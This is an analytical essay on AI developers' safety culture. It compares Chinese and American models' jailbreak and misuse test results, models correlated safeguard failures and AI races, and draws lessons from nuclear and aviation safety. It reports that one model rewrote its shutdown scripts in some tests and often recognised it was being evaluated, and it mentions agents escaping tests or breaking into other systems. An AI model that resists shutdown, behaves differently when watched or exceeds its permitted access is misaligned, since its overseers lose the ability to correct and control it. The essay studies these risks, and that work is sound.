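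Weak safeguards do less harm in a less capable model. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and the model succeeds for 70% of the rest. An attacker's overall chance of success is then 7%. With a model like Kimi K3, which stops no attackers and succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is 10%. The 90% is invented, but the example shows that models with very different safeguards can pose similar risks.

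### What Chinese evaluators found

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, began monitoring models from 15 developers in 2025. According to its *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak, and 20% scored below 60. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80. Safeguards against biological misuse were weaker. On one test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%.

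DeepSeek later hired Concordia AI to test the August 2026 version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) compares it with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The new version was less capable of causing serious harm than the leading models, and substantially safer than its predecessor. But it rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12% with them.

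The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of danger. The 40% and 12% figures from the shutdown test call for some caution, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and may behave differently when it thinks a situation is real.

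The Chinese state also compares Chinese models with each other. In July 2025, the government think tank CAICT tested the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to the ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

### Two countries or two companies?

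Every American model in CAISI's safeguard comparisons came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the same two companies that did best in Concordia's monitoring. Concordia also tested models from Google and xAI, and neither company's models stayed above 80. The clearest divide in Concordia's jailbreak results is therefore between OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and all the other developers, including American ones, on the other.

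Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a blog post about another set of tests, describes a similar spread. Jailbreaks hardly ever worked on Claude but worked more than 30% of the time on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. If CAISI had chosen those two models to represent the United States, the gap with DeepSeek would probably have been smaller.

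The gap in CAISI's jailbreak test would probably not have disappeared. It was 86 percentage points, far more than the spread of about 30 points among these American models, although the two tests used different questions and attacks. DeepSeek's models seem to have been unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks, even compared with other Chinese models. MEXC reports that in June 2026 the research group Neo Research found that an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

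The biology results look more like a national pattern, because the American models all did better than GLM-5.2, which did better than the other Chinese models. But CAISI's safeguard and security tests covered only two American companies and three Chinese ones. Even if the five companies were ranked at random, the two American ones would take the top two places one time in ten.

CAISI compared only American and Chinese models, so its results can't show whether a European model, such as one from Mistral, would do better or worse than either group.

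National culture can't easily explain changes over time, as was also the case at Korean Air. DeepSeek made V4 Pro substantially safer in less than four months. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Open weights, money and borrowed training

Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops* that most Chinese AI companies release their models' weights. The leading American models are closed, so a comparison of countries can easily become a comparison of open and closed models.

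In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without added filters, as a company hosting its own copy might. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between these products, but less fair as a test of how carefully the developers trained their models, because only the American models had filters. Concordia's results for DeepSeek show how much guardrails alone can affect measured safety.

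The best available check is gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in CAISI's DeepSeek study. Its abilities were close to those of R1-0528 overall, according to results that CAISI published in December 2025:

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | 49.5% | 35.5% |
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.6% | 44.6% |
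| Science (GPQA) | 71.2% | 81.3% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 72.9% | 73.3% |

If the 8% in the jailbreak test is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, and that only if the other three answered none. This is far below DeepSeek's 94%, so open weights and lower ability probably don't explain most of the gap. OpenAI seems to have trained its open model to resist misuse much better than DeepSeek did, but this again compares two companies rather than two countries.

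More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In Concordia's 2025 monitoring, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

Money and computing power could matter more than safety culture. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several people interviewed around China's main AI conference argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing. The report also describes these laboratories as generally treating safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. A model could be poorly tested for either reason, and test scores can't show which.

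Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a method called distillation. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States accuses China of using distillation to extract abilities from American models, and that China denies it. A model distilled from an American one might reproduce the original's useful answers without its refusals, or it might reproduce both. Either way, its safety score would partly reflect the American company's choices.

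Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is itself a decision about safety, so a comparison that adjusts for release type may remove part of the effect of safety culture. But an open release is not necessarily careless, since Chinese companies also use open models to win customers. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba has kept its most powerful new model closed and that Z.ai reviewed GLM 5.3's security before releasing its weights in stages.

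### What each state counts as unsafe

Governments don't agree on which answers are failures. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English.

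ChinAI reports that CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and described this as a new kind of "content security risk". A model that repeats the Chinese Communist Party's position on a political question could score lower on an American test and higher on a Chinese one, so any overall safety score that includes political answers will depend on who wrote the test.

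China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. According to Asia Society, Chinese regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If that focus leaves a company little time for other dangers, a poor score on an American safety test in biology may reflect the state's priorities rather than its engineers'.

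There is more agreement about the worst dangers. Both CAISI and Concordia test for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Thorbecke notes that the Chinese government's latest AI safety framework, from September 2026, adds the risk of losing control of AI. Comparisons limited to these dangers should therefore be less sensitive to politics.

### Who runs the tests?

CAISI has a national interest in the outcome of its comparisons. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek study as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" which showed that "American AI dominates". An agency with this task could choose American models that compare well without falsifying any result.

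But CAISI has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message. It reported that GLM-5.2 was resistant to hijacking, and CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Concordia had a different conflict of interest, because DeepSeek paid for its study. The two organizations agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek couldn't change or veto the findings. Concordia may want to work for DeepSeek again, but it reported that the model resisted shutdown in 40% of cases, which is unfavorable to DeepSeek.

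An American agency and Concordia, a Beijing organisation, both found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's. This shared finding is the most convincing result, because Concordia had no national reason to favour the American companies. No comparable evidence supports ranking China against the United States as a whole.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

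A fair study would need many more companies. Suppose that safety scores typically vary between companies in the same country by a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a study tests *n* companies in each of two countries. The standard error of the gap between the two national averages is

15 × √(2/*n*)

With two companies per country, the error in the measured gap is 15 points, so the gap must reach about 30 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With seven companies per country, the error is 8 points, so a gap of about 16 is enough. Asking each model thousands more questions would do little to reduce this error. A sample of seven is feasible for China, since CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least that many Chinese developers with highly capable models.

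The study could then separate the main causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause of a gap | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Release type | Open models against open models, and closed against closed |
| Filters | Each model with and without its developer's guardrails |
| Ability | Pairs of models with similar scores on ability tests |
| Budget | Companies with similar computing power and safety staff |
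| Distillation | Models with and without training on foreign models' outputs |
| Political definitions | Separate scores for political content and for dangers that both states recognise |
| Evaluator's interests | The same models and secret questions, tested by both sides |

Researchers can already find some pairs of models with similar overall ability. On CAISI's ability scale, where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, so DeepSeek's model had only about a third better odds. GPT-5.5 would be a poor match because it scored 1,260, which gave it more than ten times the odds of either. However, GPT-5.4 mini is closed and DeepSeek's model is open, so a difference in safety between them could come from nationality or release type.

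Budgets and distillation are harder to check because evaluators would need records that companies keep secret. Evaluators should also commit to a set of models and tests before seeing any results, and test in several languages, since a model may be safe in English but unsafe in Arabic.

Joint testing is politically difficult but has some support in China. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a Chinese government expert group, has called for work towards countries recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Academics from different countries already test models together. For *A Safety Report* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues from Chinese, Australian and American universities tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8.

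Any gap that remained after all these checks would show only that the products differ. To connect it with safety culture, evaluators would have to find out whether each developer had looked for the weakness before release, and what it did if it found it. Z.ai published test results for GLM-5.2's coding ability but none for its safeguards. It may have tested the safeguards and kept the results private, but only its own records could show whether it did.

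## What place does safety culture have in an analysis of catastrophic risk?

A test of a finished model can't show how likely its developer is to ignore an alert or run a dangerous experiment. Anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has to account for such mistakes, but analysts disagree about which part of the estimate should include them.

### A source of risk or an amplifier?

The primer in which CNAS singled out China sorts 22 issues that influence catastrophic AI risk into four dimensions: new capabilities, technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions of AI development. "Deficient safety cultures" are one of five issues in the last dimension, along with others such as competitive pressure and underinvestment in safety research. CNAS thinks the 22 issues are most likely to cause a catastrophe in combination.

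*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives organisations a much larger place. It names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, rogue AIs and organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations developing it. It treats these accidents separately from the race because disasters also happen without competition. In 1979, for example, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk with poorly maintained safety systems accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people.

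Another of their examples, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, fits less well, because NASA, the US space agency, evidently put itself under pressure without a competitor. The space race had largely ended by then, but *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer on an OECD site, describes NASA managers who were determined to keep up a rapid launch schedule to justify the cost of the shuttle. They pushed for the launch after engineers had warned about the cold.

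Hendrycks and colleagues also tell an invented story about weak safety culture. A company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for a more capable model. The other executives overrule him, he resigns, and terrorists later use the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The company's culture made the theft possible, but the catastrophe is also a case of malicious use. An analyst who estimated the risk from each of the four sources separately and added the estimates would count this catastrophe twice.

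*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and treats accidents, corporate indifference and races as amplifiers that worsen all three. Safety culture fits better among these amplifiers than as a separate kind of risk. Suppose careful developers would leave a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system. A poor safety culture that doubled both would raise the total from about 2% to about 4% without adding a new kind of catastrophe.

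### Complex systems and reliable organisations

Accident researchers disagree about how much a good safety culture can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, if people run them for long enough. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed.

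Perrow thought that systems with unforeseen interactions and fast-spreading failures place contradictory demands on the people who run them. Staff on the spot need to use their own judgement to handle the interactions, but containing the failures requires strict central control. If he is right, a better safety culture makes accidents rarer, but only making the system simpler or its parts less tightly linked can remove the danger.

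High reliability theory starts from organisations that run dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Their staff study near misses, report their own mistakes and rehearse surprises. They also share priorities so thoroughly that they can act independently without working against each other, which is an answer to Perrow's contradiction. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight, has a similar culture. According to *Reflections on safety*, the navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. The submarine it lost in 1968, the Scorpion, was uncertified because of schedule pressure.

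These successes are encouraging, but researchers picked the organisations because they were successful, and others with the same habits may have had disasters. High reliability organisations also avoid learning by trial and error where they can, whereas AI developers depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these organisations' methods to AI companies but don't consider them a complete solution, partly because even the developers of AI models don't fully understand how the models work.

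AI agents seem to fit Perrow's theory well. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, which applies the theory to AI, predicts that different algorithms will interact directly as they become more common. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents interacted this way without permission. Complexity explains why this surprised the company at first, but not why the tests continued for weeks after staff had noticed the messages. High reliability theory is more useful for explaining that delay.

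The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to the emphasis on reliability. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI, including the principle that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The accident could therefore happen without any part failing. Similarly, a company could have conscientious staff who test every component and still build a dangerous product if nobody is responsible for how people will use it.

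### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a developer has four safeguards against a dangerous agent: an isolated test environment, software that monitors the agent, an on-call team and limits on what the agent can access. Each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

Now suppose that a common cause disables all four once in 100. A deadline might lead the company to test the environment hastily, leave the monitor off, tell the on-call team not to interrupt and grant the agent extra access. The probability that all four fail is now

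0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

which is about 100 times higher. The developer could try to reduce it in several ways:

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| Make one safeguard ten times more reliable | 1.00% |
| Add a fifth safeguard with the same weakness | 1.00% |
| Halve the common cause | 0.51% |
| Add a fifth safeguard that the common cause can't affect | 0.10% |

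Better technology barely helps if the same deadline can still make all the safeguards fail. A fifth safeguard run by people outside the company helps a great deal, even if it fails as often as the others, because the company's deadline doesn't affect the people running it.

The result depends on the invented figure of once in 100. If the common cause occurred once in 10,000 instead, it would only double the risk. Something other than safety culture could also be the common cause, such as a software flaw that defeats several safeguards in a well-run company.

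In nuclear power, a single cause can make several pieces of equipment fail. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) describes a reactor that briefly lost all four of its emergency diesel generators in 1999, while running at full power, because a switch was in the wrong position on each one. Organisational problems can also disable equipment that has little in common. At another plant, a boiler and a steam valve failed, and the evidence strongly suggested that poor priorities among the staff caused both failures.

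*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) cites an American industry figure of 0.0138 for pairs of diesel generators, meaning that about 1.4% of failure events disable both. If each generator fails 1% of the time, the chance of losing both is then about 1 in 2,700, rather than the 1 in 10,000 expected from coincidence alone. So even in a strictly regulated industry, a pair of generators is more likely to be lost to a shared failure than to coincidence.

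Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate layers of protection with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They include safety culture as one slice, which probably understates its importance, because culture also affects how many holes the other slices have. Several of OpenAI's safeguards failed together in the Hugging Face attack. This is what one would expect if culture were the common cause, though it doesn't prove that it was.

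### The weakest of ten developers

The same kind of arithmetic applies to a whole industry. Suppose there are ten developers, nine with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and one with a 2% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.98 ≈ 2.9%

Halving the risk at the worst developer reduces the total to 1.9%, while halving it at all nine others reduces the total only to 2.4%.

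The most important assumption is that the weakest developer can cause a catastrophe at all. A careless company whose models can't do much harm may be less dangerous than a careful company with the most capable models in the world. The table shows what happens if the tenth developer is less dangerous than it first seemed:

| Risk at the tenth developer | Total | After halving the tenth developer's risk | After halving the risk at the other nine |
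|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The tenth developer deserves more attention than the other nine only if its risk exceeds their combined risk of about 0.9%. Nobody knows whether any real developer is that much worse than the rest. The companies with the lowest safety grades generally don't have the most capable models, but open-weight releases and rapid progress could soon give them models capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

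The example also assumes that the developers' accidents are independent and that halving the risk is equally easy everywhere. A flaw in software that several companies use could cause accidents at all of them. The worst developer may still have easy improvements to make, or may refuse to make any.

If a single developer with weak safety practices can cause a catastrophe, the typical company is a poor guide to a country's risk. Ten companies with a 0.2% risk each have a combined risk of about 2.0%. If nine of them had a 0.1% risk and the tenth had a 2% risk, the combined risk would rise to about 2.9%, even though the typical company would be twice as safe.

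### What a race does to caution

Companies with good intentions may still take fewer precautions if they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, winning depends more on capability than on taking fewer precautions.

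A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival to a safe AI is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has extra risk, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

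*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, full enmity and a *µ* of 2, *s* is 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Their formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
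| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, if skill matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. The model covers only knowledge about capability, so it gives no reason to keep accidents or safety practices secret.

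Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge leaving out differences in enmity between teams and how a race develops over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that AI may need to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. Either factor would probably make teams more careful.

The model also leaves out safety culture. It assumes that every team dislikes a disaster equally and gets exactly the level of safety it chooses, while a real company can decide to be careful and fail because its staff don't report problems. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the Hugging Face attack showed that an AI system can cause harm during testing, before anyone has won. The model explains well why reasonable people might cut precautions, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

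### Organisational factors in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Their main method, probabilistic risk assessment, often uses fault trees, which start with an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling stops only when two pumps fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000, plus an allowance for causes common to both. The tree usually leaves out the maintenance department, although it looks after both pumps and poor maintenance could make both more likely to fail.

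Ghosh and Apostolakis describe several attempts to include it. One is the omega factor, which splits the failure rate of a component into two parts:

failure rate = inherent rate + rate due to organisational factors

Omega is the ratio of failures caused by organisational factors to failures from other causes. In ten years of reports on one type of emergency pump, organisational factors such as poor training or procedures caused 75% of the failures. That makes omega 3, so the pumps failed four times as often as they would have without those problems. If an accident required two such pumps to fail independently, organisational problems would make it 16 times as likely.

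Analysts use another method, the Work Process Analysis Model, to find failures that are linked because they involve the same people or procedures. They give each pair of failures a correlation, for example 1 for two similar human errors and 0.01 for faults in two dissimilar pieces of hardware, and then recalculate the probability of each combination. In a trial using preliminary estimates, this doubled the expected frequency of reactor core damage.

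A doubling is much less than the hundredfold increase in the four-safeguard example. One likely reason is that ordinary nuclear assessments already make some allowance for common causes. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI developer's safeguards, with no such allowance, could underestimate the risk by much more than a factor of two.

### Why the numbers are disputed

Pence (2020), in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reviews a debate that has lasted since the 1980s. Some analysts think a separate organisational term adds little, because equipment failure rates come from real plants and already reflect how well those plants are run. Pence replies that industry averages hide differences between plants and don't change when a plant's management gets worse. Both points are reasonable, but an analyst who adds an organisational penalty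 to a failure rate that already includes bad maintenance will count that maintenance twice and overestimate the danger.

The weights in these models also depend heavily on expert judgement, and the evidence linking safety culture to plant performance is modest. Peters, Morrow and colleagues (2019), in *Organizational Factors in PRA*, cite a 2010 survey of 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better safety culture scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns the following year (a correlation of −0.27) and needed less extra oversight (−0.30). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between sites. Pence says the same study found no significant correlation with accident and incident rates. Peters and colleagues' account is probably more reliable, because Morrow led the study, but they stress that the study can't show cause and effect.

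Peters and colleagues warn that choices made to protect workers can have uncertain effects on the risk to the public. They mention the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where concern for workers' safety kept staff indoors in 1992. An organisation's habits also change faster than its equipment. Staff tend to be vigilant after an accident and relax as the memory fades, so a risk estimate made this year may be wrong next year.

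There are also political obstacles. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes the NRC as poorly prepared to evaluate management and the nuclear industry as a formidable opponent of regulation it considers intrusive.

Progress in modelling organisational factors has been slow, and a complete model of a plant's organisation is a long way off. In 2019 Peters and colleagues, most of whom worked for the NRC, called the treatment of these factors a "long-standing grand challenge". Bui and colleagues are now trying to replace some of the sparse accident data with simulations of wear and maintenance. They simulated a single coupling in the oil system of a diesel generator and found that uncertainty about how often workers repair it incorrectly mattered more than uncertainty about the physics of cracking. Including the result lowered the industry's common cause figure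 from 0.0138 to 0.0136.

Leveson doubts that probabilities are the right approach at all. Her alternative, as Dobbe explains it, is to identify states that a system must never enter and make sure somebody can detect and prevent them. This avoids inventing numbers, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which dangers to deal with first, and even rough probabilities can help.

Safety culture can also distort estimates of risk. According to *Reflections on safety*, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. Two losses are too few to establish the true risk precisely, but if the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. An organisation with a poor safety culture may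 therefore publish the most reassuring figures.

### Estimates of AI risk

Most public estimates of AI risk are overall judgements. Geoffrey Irving, for example, puts the chance of human extinction at around 50%, but that estimate doesn't show how much of the risk he attributes to careless organisations. Surveys have the same limitation. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports that 61% of respondents to a survey on AI and national security thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached their threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That figure depends on both the respondents' thresholds and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

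Some recent assessments are more detailed, but they do not combine culture and probability. Concordia AI's 2026 study of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested how the model behaves and did not examine how the company makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies have written about risk culture, without converting the scores into a probability of catastrophe. A developer may have a private model that combines culture and probability, but it would have the same problems as the nuclear models and far less data.

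A fault tree also needs a definite event to start from. *Engineering a safer world*, a LessWrong post that applies Leveson's ideas to AI, describes loss of control more as a process, possibly a vicious cycle, than as a single decisive moment. If that is right, an analyst could more easily estimate the chance of a particular failure, such as an agent escaping from a test, than the chance of losing control in general.

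AI developers could at least check whether their safeguards fail together. If four safeguards are independent and each fails one time in ten, about 15% of the cases with any failure will involve more than one. A developer that found 40% in its incident records would have good reason to look for a common cause. But the records contain only the failures that staff noticed and reported, so the check will be least reliable in companies with weak safety cultures, which need it most.

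## How can a weak safety culture be improved, at home and abroad?

Finding that several safeguards share a weakness helps only if a company can do something about it. Older industries have spent decades trying to change how people behave around danger. Two of their best-known reforms are team training for pilots and reviews of nuclear plants by people from other plants.

### Teaching pilots to speak and to listen

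In 1978 United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, after the captain failed to act on his crew's warnings. In the early 1980s airlines began introducing crew resource management, training in which pilots practise raising concerns, listening to them and sharing out the work. Early courses concentrated on individual mistakes, and later ones also covered teamwork and habits across the airline.

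Noort and colleagues used their transcripts of cockpit conversations before accidents to check whether crews changed once the training began. Crews in the later accidents raised fewer hazards, not more as the researchers had expected, but responded better to the ones they did raise. The researchers concluded that both changes happened only where power distance was low.

The drop in warnings may be good news. A first officer who gets a proper answer doesn't need to repeat himself, and a flight saved by a warning doesn't appear in a collection of accidents. Suppose 100 flights get into trouble, and on 50 of them the first officer gives several warnings. Before the training, captains act in time on 10 of those 50. The other 40 crash, as do the 50 flights with few or no warnings, so 44% of the crashes contain several warnings. After the training, first officers speak up just as often, but captains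 act in time on 40 of the 50. There are now 60 crashes, and only 10 of them, or 17%, contain several warnings.

The difference between flat and steep hierarchies is less certain. It accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how well crews listened. The study also used 1981 as the starting point for all airlines, although they adopted the training at different times, so the trend may partly reflect other changes in flying. Noort and colleagues recommend adapting the courses to steeper hierarchies. Korean Air's recovery suggests that reform can work in such hierarchies, although the airline changed much more than its training.

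### Nuclear operators review each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review their plants. Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* calls the industry's self-regulation after the accident a surprising success. INPO's ratings can cost companies money. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, insurers use them to set premiums, and investors use them to judge the companies' shares.

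Chernobyl persuaded nuclear operators elsewhere that an accident at one plant affects every plant, according to *Our history* by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The operators founded WANO in 1989, and every commercial operator is now a member. WANO sends teams from other companies to review a plant and suggest improvements. The American Academy describes WANO as lacking real authority, and its findings, unlike INPO's, did not affect insurance premiums.

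Five months after the Fukushima accident, WANO's managing director reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011) that the association had reviewed every nuclear station in the world, but that 21 stations had missed its target of a review every six years. About 30 reactors never reported any events. Of the most important events of 2010, 62% were directly related to experience the industry already had. Performance indicators had improved over 20 years but had levelled off in the last five, and the worst quarter of plants had not caught up with the best.

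On one of his slides, he asked, "Did WANO fail?" Its teams had looked mainly at how people ran the plants. WANO's chairman, quoted in Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), said WANO had not applied the lessons of past disasters to reactor design. Careful reviewers can therefore visit every plant and still miss a fatal weakness if it lies outside what they were asked to check.

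WANO then tightened the system. Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists changes that include grading plants and reviewing them every four years. Each plant also gets a follow-up after two years, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A WANO official later told Nuclear Engineering International that no silent reactors remained.

It is hard to say how much safer any of this has made nuclear power. In 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, the IAEA, which runs its own reviews, found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95% of its teams' findings. But those plants were in countries that had invited the reviewers, and fixing what reviewers notice doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) cites a complaint that governments ignored many recommendations, perhaps because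 they mainly wanted to be told their plants were safe.

WANO works under strict confidentiality, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. This probably encourages plants to be honest with reviewers. But so few of the findings are public that researchers can't easily link reviews to results, as Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) point out in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*.

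### Why AI is a harder case

Pilots agree that crashes are a real danger and are on board when one happens, whereas AI developers disagree about which dangers are real, and the worst ones are rare, lie in the future or would mostly hurt other people. An AI engineer can work for years without suffering from a mistake, so experience does little to keep her careful.

Aviation and nuclear power also maintain caution through routine. Flight crews run through checklists before every flight and practise engine failures in simulators. Nobody has an equivalent drill for an AI system that slowly gains influence over a government. Many AI researchers learned their habits in universities, where people value openness and few worry about the consequences of their work, or in startups, where people admire speed. Managers who want to change these habits will struggle if they keep hiring people who don't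 share their concern about safety.

These obstacles have become a little smaller since July 2026. Engineers who disagree about the risk of human extinction can still agree that agents shouldn't break into other companies' systems. Agents also escape from tests often enough for companies to rehearse their response. A company could stage an escape every few months without telling the on-call team, and measure how long the team takes to stop the test. These drills would prepare staff for familiar accidents, though perhaps not for very different ones.

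The nuclear industry has another advantage that AI may lack. After a meltdown, regulators and voters may turn against every reactor, so operators have a strong reason to help a careless rival become safer. An AI company might instead win customers from a rival that has had an accident. AI companies would have more reason to help careless rivals if governments responded to one company's accident by stopping work at all of them.

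### A culture can't be installed

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warn against treating safety culture like an operating system that engineers can install. People form a culture over years, partly in response to who gets promoted and whose objections count. A company can add a training course, a slogan and a head of safety without changing either.

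Silicon Valley Bank had the right risk department and ran the right stress test, but it didn't change what it was doing in response to the result. The test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers withdrew their money until it collapsed.

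Appointing an official critic often doesn't help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the objections were part of an exercise. They think critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

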